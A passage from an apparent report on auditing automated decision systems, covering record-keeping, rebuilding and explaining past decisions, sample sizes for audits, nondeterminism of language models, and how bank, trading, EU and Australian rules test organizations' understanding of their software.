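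Most of the vendor's concerns are about publication, which the buyer doesn't need. A vendor can give the agency its code and test results under a confidentiality agreement. If that seems too risky, the agency can send an independent expert to the vendor's premises to inspect the code and recalculate a sample of decisions. In Houston, such an expert could have checked teachers' ratings without giving anyone a copy of SAS's method. An expert would have to repeat the inspection after each major update.

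In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions. Buyers mostly use escrow to protect themselves if a vendor goes bankrupt, so it usually doesn't help an agency whose vendor is still in business but can't explain a decision. The contract could also require release in that situation. The third party should also build the program from the deposited code and run some past cases through it, to check that the code is complete and up to date.

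If a vendor refuses all of these, the agency can stop using the program for serious decisions and leave the trade secret intact. The federal court in Houston similarly said that when a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms that deny people due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district could still have used the scores to decide which teachers to observe in class. An agency has to settle this before it buys the program, because it may later have no approved way to work without it, as Arkansas found.

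## Testing whether past decisions can be reconstructed and explained

An organization can test how well it understands its system by using past decisions. An auditor picks some at random and asks staff to reconstruct each one from the records, explain it, and predict what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The staff must do this without help from the vendor or whoever wrote the program.

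### What to store

The audit depends on good records. According to Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), records must describe what the system actually did and remain unaltered until the review, and the reviewer must be able to confirm both. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll uses "traceability" to cover how and for what purpose people created the system, as well as the connection between law and code.

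*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Cobbe and colleagues want organizations to keep suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system to auditing it. For individual decisions, these include the input data, the result, the version of the system, and what any official saw and did. Cobbe and colleagues stress that the records must capture what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedures.

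For the refusal of Ines Holm's heating allowance, the agency would need these records:

| Record | In Holm's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Four payments of 1,200 euros, with their dates | Staff use figures that someone corrected later |
| Reference data | The income limit of 1,400 euros in force in January | Staff apply this year's limit to last year's case |
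| Rules or model | The exact version of the program, with its settings | Staff run today's program and get a different average |
| Output | The average of 1,600 euros, the refusal and the letter | Nobody can check whether the rebuilt result matches |
| Human action | Whether an officer saw the case, what the screen displayed and what the officer changed | Staff mistake an officer's decision for the program's |

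Inputs are easy to lose because many databases keep only the latest value. Suppose Holm's employer reports in March that the payment of 24 December was really 500 euros. If the payroll feed overwrites the old figure, a rerun gives an average of 1,367 euros and grants the allowance. Staff would see that the result had changed, but they could not tell whether the program had miscalculated in January or the data had changed since. The agency therefore needs to record both the date each fact applies to and the date the agency learned it.

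To show that nobody has altered a file, an agency can store the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. The agency should keep the hashes with an outside party, because anyone able to alter a file could probably replace its hash too.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that logs a fingerprint of every request to a language model and every reply, but by default doesn't keep the text. The fingerprints can authenticate a text that someone produces later, but they can't recover a lost one, so an agency that has to explain its decisions needs the text as well.

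Keeping everything is a poor solution. Cobbe and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overwhelmed by too many records, and that detailed files about vulnerable people create privacy risks. A trial audit can help an agency decide what to keep. Staff note every record they used and every record they looked for but could not find, and the agency adjusts its record-keeping accordingly.

### Rebuilding a decision

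The auditor first chooses which decisions to test, such as all refusals in the past year, and draws the sample from the letters the agency sent. The program's log is a worse source because the auditor could never draw a decision missing from it.

Staff receive a case number but not the original result, since people who know the answer may adjust their work until it matches. They find the stored inputs, install the version of the program used at the time and run it. The auditor then compares the result and the intermediate figures with the originals. If the rebuilt average for Holm is 1,500 euros instead of 1,600, the rebuild has failed, even though it also produced a refusal.

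A successful rerun shows that the agency kept the right files. It is little evidence that staff understand the system, because a technician can rerun a program that nobody understands. Outsiders have done something similar. After months of negotiation, the city of Rotterdam gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the model it used to score welfare recipients, its source code and the training data, which let them trace how the system scored people. None of the dozens of other cities they contacted gave them as much.

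Another staff member should therefore work out the same case by hand from the written rules. Nobody can do this for a large learned model, but staff can state what the model predicts, which facts it used and how the agency turned its score into a decision.

The auditor records how many hours staff work on each case and how many days pass before they have an answer. An answer that misses the appeal deadline counts as a failure. Many hours spent on a simple case suggest that staff had to reverse-engineer the decision, as staff at Australia's employment department did.

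Failures need to be sorted by cause, because a missing payslip may affect only one person, while a missing program version affects everyone whose case it decided. The most worrying result is a rerun with complete records that gives a different answer nobody can explain, because the same unknown fault could be present in thousands of other cases.

### The Dutch risk scores

An organization may be able to reconstruct a score even when the people who act on it cannot explain it. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications an official should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Developers trained it on past applications classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors. The highest-scoring applications went to an official,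 who received no information about why the model had picked them.

Training produced a scorecard like those lenders use, and anyone with the right version and the applicant's data could have added up the points. The authorities could have shown reviewing officials which factors had raised a score. Amnesty calls the model a black box, which fairly describes what those officials faced, but the scorecard suggests that complexity was not the main obstacle.

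One of those factors was lacking Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International concluded that using it amounted to racial profiling. The Dutch government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument because the model scored people partly on whether they were Dutch. If reviewers had seen "not a Dutch citizen" on the screen, they might have questioned it sooner, though some might have accepted it.

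A high score meant only that an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, so even a full list of factors would not have shown that the application was wrong. A reviewer still had to find an actual error. Parents who asked which information was false or what evidence was missing often got no answer. Officials could label them as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty treats the model as a small part of the scandal, which also involved harsh repayment rules and ignored warnings. Better explanations of the scores would therefore not have prevented most of the harm.

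Retraining the model made past decisions harder to reconstruct. The authorities removed the citizenship factor in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. Someone who rescored a 2017 application with the November 2018 model would have got a result that ignored citizenship, and might have wrongly concluded that the model had never used it. Investigators avoided this mistake because they obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019. They could not check earlier years because the authorities had not documented the model's training before March 2016.

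An agency should keep every trained model it has used. Storing only the data and training code is riskier, because training often involves random choices and may produce a slightly different model the next time.

Privacy rules can also become a reason to destroy evidence. Separately from the risk model, staff asked for monthly counts of applicants by nationality to look for organized fraud. An employee later deleted these database searches, citing data protection law, so investigators could not establish whether the searches had taken place every month. The agency could have removed names from the results and kept a record of each search.

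The interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) distinguishes the ability to reconstruct decisions from whether anyone still understands the whole system, but combines them in one score on the grounds that both reflect the same organizational competence. The Dutch case is a good argument for two scores, because a combined score could have given the tax authorities credit for their scorecards and hidden the fact that reviewers never saw them.

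### Comparing explanations

To test explanations, the auditor gives the same case to two staff members, who work separately. Each writes down which rule decided the case, what authorizes that rule, which facts mattered most and what change would have reversed the result. The auditor then compares their answers.

Suppose two officers each explain 50 refusals and name the same main reason in 41 of them, or 82%. This sounds good, but if both officers choose "income" for 80% of the cases and each of two other reasons for 10%, they would often agree by luck. The expected rate of lucky agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

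kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The officers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.82 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or 0.47, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The auditor should read the nine disputed cases, which may all involve the same unclear rule.

High agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right. Engineers at the Tokyo Stock Exchange and its contractor would have agreed about the failover setting because they all relied on the same incorrect manual. The auditor has to check the explanations against the rerun and the law.

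### Predicting altered cases

Predictions are harder to fake than explanations, so the auditor changes one fact in a stored case and asks staff to predict the new result in writing before running the program.

In Holm's case, the auditor could move her payment of 1 October back one day, to 30 September. The program would then count three payments, calculate an average of 1,200 euros and grant the allowance. An officer who knew the payment-date rule would predict this change, but one who knew only that Holm was over the limit would expect the same result as before, since her pay is the same.

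Some of the alterations should make no difference to the result, so that staff can't assume every change matters. But if 28 of 40 altered cases keep their original result, someone who always writes "no change" scores 70%, so the auditor should report the other 12 cases separately. Staff can't be expected to calculate a learned model's exact score, but they can be asked to predict whether the score will rise or fall and whether the decision will change.

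### How many cases to test

The number of cases depends on how small a failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose a share p of all decisions would fail the rebuild. One randomly chosen decision succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n of them all succeed is:

(1 − p)^n

To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough that, if 5% of decisions would fail, the chance of finding no failures is below 5%. For a sample of n cases, that chance is 0.95^n. Solving 0.95^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases with no failures. For a failure rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

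A single failure changes the conclusion. With one failure in 59, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from just under 5% to about 7.8%. To allow for one failure, the auditor has to add the probability of exactly one to the probability of none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none may fail | Cases needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
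| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor must choose a column before starting. Suppose they plan for 59 cases, find one failure and then extend the sample to 93, hoping to find no more. An agency with a true failure rate of 5% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to about 7.5%.

One failure isn't strong evidence of a bad agency either. Even if only 1% of an agency's decisions would fail, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including at least one. The auditor should find out why the case failed before drawing any conclusion about the agency.

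Rare types of decision need their own sample, because a random sample of 59 refusals has a 74% chance of missing a type that makes up one refusal in 200. The auditor needs another 59 refusals of that type to reach the same confidence about it. The result also applies only to the period the sample covers, and a new version of the program could make it out of date the next day.

### Replaying decisions that involved a language model

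These calculations rely on the same program giving the same result for the same inputs. A language model may give different results, and it may no longer be available when someone wants to repeat the decision.

Many organizations use models that run on the provider's computers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 from its own service on 22 January 2027. This was 60 days' notice, the minimum Anthropic promises for public models. An agency that used the model through that service to make decisions in December could not count on rerunning them in February. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it has committed to preserving models' weights, the numbers that training produces. This would help the agency only if Anthropic agreed to run the old model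 for it.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) points out that a provider may also change a model without changing its name. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision and rerunning a set of recorded cases at each update. It recommends judging the update by whether the results pass a separate check rather than by how similar the wording is. At Holm's agency, the check would be whether the right people still get the allowance.

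A language model can give different answers to the same request, even over a few days. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each reached through two services). Each deployment received 70 requests five times a day on two days. The requests asked whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". The wording of the replies varied in every deployment, and in 12 of the 14 the verdict changed on at least one request.

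OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was the least consistent when Suzuki used it through Microsoft's Azure service. Its verdict changed on 18 of the 70 requests within a day, and two runs of the same request disagreed about 14% of the time. At that rate, an auditor who reran 59 decisions once each would expect about eight mismatches even if the agency had kept perfect records. The rate for benefit decisions could be quite different, since Suzuki tested only one kind of document.

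Users can often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to remove deliberate randomness. Eight deployments rejected that setting and four ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it, but its verdict still changed on four requests through Anthropic's service. Through Amazon's service, the same model's verdict never changed within a day. That difference could be luck. However, the full reply changed on 31 requests through Anthropic and only two through Amazon, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. An agency should therefore log the service it used as well as the model.

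A one-day test may miss some of the variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts on every request within each day, but one or two verdicts, depending on the service, changed from one day to the next.

Organizations can avoid the problem by running a model themselves. Suzuki installed Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download, with software that stops other requests on the same machine from affecting the calculation. All 700 replies over two days were identical. When Suzuki turned that feature off and sent requests from eight senders at once, the replies varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdicts varied on five. Turning it on made the run take 18% longer. Suzuki built the system, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. The agency would also have to keep the same type of processor and the same settings, because changing either could change the output.

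*LLM Output Drift* (2025), which examines financial uses, recommends small models of seven to eight billion parameters for regulated work because they gave fully consistent output in its tests. Suzuki's results with a model about four times that size suggest that how an organization runs a model also affects consistency.

If an agency can't control the model, it can store the model's answer and rerun every later step. Suppose a model reads Holm's payslips and returns four dates and amounts, and an ordinary program calculates the average. Staff can check the dates and amounts against the payslips and repeat the calculation exactly.

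If the model made the decision itself, the auditor can rerun the request 20 times. If the model refuses Holm 17 times and grants the allowance three times, the refusal depended partly on chance, and the agency would struggle to justify it to a tribunal however good its records were.

If a model can give different answers to the same application, an official could also cheat by resubmitting it until the model refused it. Kroll describes the same problem with computerized lotteries, where an operator can secretly run the draw many times and choose a preferred winner. The log therefore has to include every run, even those whose answers nobody used.

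### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Language models can also give reasons for their answers, but both the answers and the reasons can change between runs, so it is risky for an agency to file those reasons as its explanation. In one of Suzuki's examples, the requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and quoted a study of ten meters. In another, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, which had tested five meters twice each. The other three runs answered "Cannot determine". An official who saw only one of the first two replies would have seen a clear verdict supported by a specific quotation.

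Even when a request got the same verdict in all five runs, the model often quoted different passages as evidence. This happened on up to 30 requests, depending on the deployment. The reasons given in one run are therefore not a dependable record of what produced the decision. They aren't necessarily false, because several passages may support the same verdict.

Asking the model for its reasons later is no better. In a new session, the model has no record of its earlier calculation except the text the agency gives it. If staff ask in March why the model refused Holm in January, it writes a new explanation from the file, much as an officer who had never handled the case would.

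The agency should store the model's reasons as part of the output and test them before relying on them. The change-and-rescore test for credit decisions can work here if the auditor repeats each run. If the model refuses an application in 18 of 20 runs with the quoted passage and 17 of 20 without it, the passage probably had little effect on its own. The auditor should also remove related passages together, as with related facts in a credit application.

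## What regulators and auditors now require and check

Asking staff to explain past decisions takes them away from other work, so many organizations will do it only if a regulator or auditor insists. An inspector visiting Ines Holm's agency could ask for the heating-allowance program's manual and for proof that two people approved the last change. These would show that a document exists and that staff followed a process, but not whether anyone understands the program. To find that out, the inspector would have to give an officer Holm's file and ask where the 1,600 euros came from. Few existing rules or audits require anything like that.

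### Trading firms

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers that send orders to exchanges. Each broker must have written controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The certificate gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask how the systems work, but the rule doesn't require them to know. A few months before Knight Capital's trading failure, its chief executive signed a certificate attesting to the firm's processes instead of its controls. The SEC attributed this to a drafting error that he hadn't noticed. A better certificate would list, for each trading system, who had explained it to the chief executive and when.

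European Union rules from 2017 require firms that trade by algorithm to assess themselves every year. Risk managers write a report on the trading systems and controls, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. Firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice their recent peak in message traffic. Knight's router might have done well on that test, because its problem was not a lack of speed.

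The same rules require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in contact with colleagues who know the details. Laws rarely specify what people must understand, and under these rules the firm judges whether its own staff meet the standard. A supervisor could check in an afternoon by asking a compliance officer and an algorithm's developer what would make that algorithm stop trading, then comparing their answers.

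### Bank models in the United States and Britain

SR 11-7, the guidance on managing models that US bank supervisors issued in 2011, called for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. An examiner could test this by giving the documentation to someone new to the model and asking them questions about it. The guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

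The Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has only two sentences on documentation, mostly about keeping operations going and tracking recommendations. It sets no minimum frequency for reviews. Banks should still keep an inventory of their models, with enough information to understand the risks.

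Both versions call for "effective challenge", in which experts criticize a model and get it changed where necessary. Under the 2026 text, these experts need technical knowledge, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The government lawyers who doubted Robodebt in 2014 had the knowledge but apparently lacked the standing to change it.

The part of the guidance on challenging models comes closest to a comprehension test, because reviewers can't challenge a model well without understanding it. But a bank can fake a challenge by filing the minutes of a meeting at which experts asked a few polite questions. An examiner should count how many challenges led to a change in a model or in how the bank used it. If reviewers examined 200 models in two years and changed none of them, the examiner should read some of the reviews. Even a good review shows only what the reviewers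 know, and the staff who use the model every day may know much less.

A model can pass most other parts of validation without anyone understanding it. Banks compare its predictions with what happened and watch for signs that it is getting worse. If they find the theory behind it hard to evaluate, they may compare it with another model instead. In the pneumonia case, a second model trained on the same hospital records would probably have rated patients with asthma as low risk, just as the opaque one did.

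The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. So it doesn't cover a bank's forty-year-old fee calculator or the language model that reads customers' payslips, although staff could easily lose track of how either behaves. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

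Banks may also give less attention to models they consider immaterial, based on each model's purpose and its importance to their business decisions. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial harm, but a model that wrongly refuses small loans could hurt thousands of applicants while barely affecting the bank's accounts. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the reform also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The reform does not change lenders' duties under Regulation B.

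The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that nobody can explain a model would therefore have to connect that to a violation or an unsafe practice before regulators could act.

A lighter approach has some advantages. Detailed requirements can produce long documentation that nobody reads, and a bank with five simple models doesn't need the same routines as one with five hundred. But the 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which are the most likely to have models still in use after the people who built them have left.

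Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a set of principles that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published in 2023. The principles cover inventories, governance, development, independent validation, and how to deal with a model's weaknesses. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services* describes them as technology-agnostic. They also ask banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, even when these don't count as models. A hand-written lending program could therefore get a proper review in Britain even though the American guidance wouldn't require one. An examiner in either country would still have to question staff to find out what they know.

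### What UK financial firms say about their own understanding

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have asked firms how well they understand their AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of their third survey, which had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% a "complete understanding".

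Those percentages cover about 100 firms, since 85% of the 118 used AI or planned to. So roughly 46 firms chose "partial" and 34 chose "complete". Each firm gave one answer for all its uses of AI, so a large international bank, which typically had 49, counted the same as a firm with one. The firms rated 62% of all their uses as low importance, so someone who answered "partial" may have been thinking of a tool that summarizes meetings or a model that sets insurance prices.

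Nobody checked the answers. The illusion of explanatory depth probably inflated some of them, and a firm may not want to tell its regulator that it is confused. Other answers could understate what a firm understands. An expert who knows how hard it is to interpret a neural network might choose "partial", while a manager who has only seen the vendor's slides chooses "complete". The regulators could test the answers by asking ten firms from each group to explain the same 20 past decisions. If the "complete" firms did no better, the question would be measuring confidence rather than understanding.

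Of the firms already using AI, 81% reported having some method for explaining its results, and 64% reported using Shapley values. But a firm can calculate Shapley values for every refusal and still not know why another method would give a different main reason.

The most useful finding is that firms attributed their partial understanding largely to using other companies' models. The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems firms considered most important, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators warn against comparing the two surveys directly, because the respondents and the scope of the questions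 differed.

According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, only 24% of firms (about 25, if all 105 answered) said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The 24% doesn't show a fall from 34% in 2024, because the earlier question covered all AI systems and this one covers only those from outside suppliers.

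The 81% is easier to interpret than the 24%, because a firm knows whether it relies on a supplier's word even if it misjudges its own understanding. The 81% is also worrying, given the errors in Arkansas's home-care software. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI.

DIGIT also reports that 94% of firms in the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. An auditor who checks only for a policy therefore can't tell whether a firm monitors or reviews its systems.

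Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that firms chose whether to take part. Those that understand their systems least may have been less likely to answer, in which case the true figures are worse. But busy firms with good controls may also have chosen not to answer.

### Public audits

Public auditors can demand evidence that surveys can't obtain. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies used. It checked who was responsible for each one, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements. One finding was about comprehension. The office that manages identity data depended on a program to judge passport photographs but could not independently verify that it judged them correctly.

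A clean result in such an audit would be less informative, because an agency can have a named owner, a privacy assessment and secure passwords and still be unable to say why the program rejected a particular photograph. In each review, the auditors could also ask staff to explain ten rejections without calling the supplier.

In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selected tax returns for the audits it uses to estimate unpaid tax. The IRS had begun using AI models for this but had not finished documenting their main components and technical specifications. GAO recommended finishing the documentation, partly so that the IRS would retain its knowledge when staff changed.

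That recommendation was sensible, and it came while people who had worked on the models were presumably still there to ask. Once the documents are finished, the tax agency could test them by having an analyst from another team use them to select a small batch of returns, then comparing that batch with the model's selection.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner did a more limited check. In October 2025 it searched the websites of 23 agencies that are allowed by statute to automate decisions, and it published the results in January 2026. Four agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions in the information they must publish. Nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy on automated decisions.

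The OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could find out about an agency's automated decisions with a few simple searches, and didn't question the agencies themselves. Some of the 19 that disclosed nothing may not automate any decisions, since being permitted to do so doesn't mean they do. The OAIC found outside evidence of use at only two of them. A good web page also doesn't show that anyone at the agency can explain its system, and an agency with excellent internal records could have done badly on this test.

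Still, the check is easy for anyone to repeat, and it could lead to a better one. The commissioner could write to all 23 agencies to ask which decisions they automate and who can explain each one. An agency that can't supply a name within a month would be a good candidate for a full audit.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has much more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring and public benefits. Before developers sell such a system or put it into use, they must write technical documentation that covers its general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for those choices. Written reasons would fill at least part of the gap that Naur thought documents always leave.

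The system must also record events automatically, and the organization using it must keep those logs for at least six months. An agency that kept them only that long might have no logs from January when a tribunal heard an appeal in September. The logs also may not contain everything an auditor needs to rebuild a decision, such as the exact version of the model.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to properly understand its abilities and limitations, and the organization must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organization for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

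If people use that right, it could become a good test of whether an organization understands its own decisions. A regulator could take 50 requests made to one bank and record how many the bank's staff answered without the vendor's help, how long they took, and whether the answers pass the change-and-rescore test. If the bank sends everyone the same paragraph, the regulator should ask staff to explain a few of the cases in person.

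For most systems of this type, the developer itself checks whether it has met the requirements, though authorities can demand the documentation later. The duties on high-risk systems in areas such as credit and benefits were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

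The Act doesn't cover hand-written rules, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt's averaging or the software behind Australia's job-seeker penalties. Benefits agencies could run such programs for decades without being subject to any of the Act's duties.

### Australia's unfinished response to Robodebt

After Robodebt, Australia had good reason to write rules for simple software. The Robodebt inquiry recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions (Recommendation 17.1). Under it, people would have a clear route to a review and a plain-language explanation of how the system works, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules. The inquiry also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2).

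The government replied that it would consider both, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. That September the department was still consulting, according to Kyabram Free Press' *push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* criticised the government for still not committing to introduce safeguards. That is a little harsh, since the government was preparing its own bill, but Australia still had no such law three years after the inquiry reported.

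On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill to fill the gap. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, tell people when automation has determined an outcome, give them a fast review, and let officials oversee and overrule the software in high-risk cases. The Kyabram Free Press reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill.

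The bill's supporters point to aged care. In November 2025 the health department made its assessors use a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets older people's level of funding from the answers assessors collect. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and got a lower level of support, and that the assessors could not overrule the program. The department received 834 requests for an internal review. Without the total number of assessments or the results of the reviews, that figure is weak evidence of how often the program was wrong.

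The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it. According to Chaney, the government then relented, but only in aged care and only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

The power to overrule a program is valuable because it works even if nobody understands the program. An assessor who has just watched someone struggle to stand up can see that the lowest level of care is wrong without knowing how the software chose it. But limiting the power to "clearly incorrect" results weakens it. If the government expects the assessor to point to an error in the calculation, the assessor needs knowledge of the program that they don't have.

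Auditors could count how often assessors overrule the program. If they never do, the program may be very good, or the assessors may be afraid to disagree with it or not know that they can. If assessors repeatedly overrule the same kind of result, someone should examine the rule that produces it.

The dispute over the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is about discretion. A 2026 bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which iTnews says include exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, told a Senate committee that the bill would let the scheme's chief executive automate a broad range of administrative actions.

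Ed Santow, the institute's co-director and a former Human Rights Commissioner, said such decisions would be harder to review and that the bill needed much better safeguards. An article published by the same university (UTS, 2026) calls for the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and which aren't.

The job-seeker penalties show what can happen when software leaves out a discretion. If a program is supposed to apply one, someone has to decide in advance what counts in a person's favor and by how much. The agency should be able to show a tribunal those choices and name whoever made them, because otherwise nobody has really exercised the discretion.

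From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) explains that "computer program" includes ordinary rule-based software, so the duty covers a wider range of software than the EU's AI Act.

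It requires organizations to know very little, though. An agency like Holm's could comply by writing that a program uses wage records to decide applications for a heating allowance, and nobody would have to know about the payment dates. The law gives people no right to contest a decision or request more information, and organizations don't have to tell them that a program was involved. Western Australia went further in July 2026. Its public bodies must notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how they used automation, and let people ask for a human to intervene.

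### Examiners inside the organization

Most of these checks rely on what an organization chooses to write down or report. Bank regulators also place resident examiners inside the largest banks for long periods. These examiners can see things that no one records, such as which employee everyone calls when a program malfunctions, or how a team reacts when that employee is on holiday.

A resident examiner could test comprehension with very little disruption by asking the team that runs the system about one randomly chosen rule each day, without notice. The examiner would ask what the rule does, what authorizes it, and what would happen if its limit changed. If staff can't explain one rule in ten, the examiner has an 88% chance of finding at least one such rule in 20 questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Staff can't prepare for the questions in advance, and the examiner can see whether they answer from memory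 or turn to a document, the vendor or an AI tool.

She could also sit in on the investigation of a failure and record how long it takes to diagnose, which researchers would need to know for the comparison Ginac proposes.

Placing examiners on site isn't enough. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank. A Senate inquiry later found that the regulator had received reports of broken risk limits and had not followed up on them. Examiners can also become too friendly with the people they watch, or come to share their assumptions. Rotating examiners helps, but each new one has to learn the systems. A regulator should therefore keep a record of the examiner's questions and the staff's answers, so that a successor can repeat some of the questions.

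Some AI companies have recently accepted a similar arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements under which assessors from four outside organizations, including METR, work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

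These evaluators study the risks of advanced AI, not whether a bank can explain a refusal. The arrangements show that companies with valuable secrets can give outsiders access and let them publish. That weakens the argument that a benefits agency's software vendor could never do the same. However, the companies agreed voluntarily, and an examiner the organization can send away is in a weaker position than one with legal powers.

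Full-time examiners would cost too much for most public agencies. An ombudsman or audit office could instead place someone in an agency for four weeks a year, without announcing the weeks in advance, starting with systems that can stop a person's income. That would be enough time to ask the 20 questions at one per working day.

### What each instrument tests

| Instrument | Do documents exist? | Did staff follow a process? | Does anyone understand the system? |
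|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Yes | Yes, through an annual review | No, the chief executive only has to certify |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Yes, by self-assessment | Partly, for compliance staff, but the firm judges |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through expert challenge and readable documentation |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Yes, but not enforceable | Yes, but not enforceable | Partly, through expert challenge |
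| UK bank principles (SS1/23) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through independent validation |
| UK financial surveys | Firms report it | Firms report it | Firms give their own opinion |
| Dutch audit of nine algorithms | Yes | Yes | Partly, where auditors asked how an agency checked its program |
| GAO review of tax models | Yes | Partly | No |
| OAIC website review | Only what agencies publish | No | No |
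| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mostly by self-assessment | Partly, through duties on overseers and the right to an explanation |
| Australian privacy-policy duty | Yes | No | No |
| Australian private member's bill | Yes | Yes | No, but officials could overrule the software |
| Resident examiner | Can inspect them | Can watch it | Can test it directly |

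## How far the warning signs can be trusted

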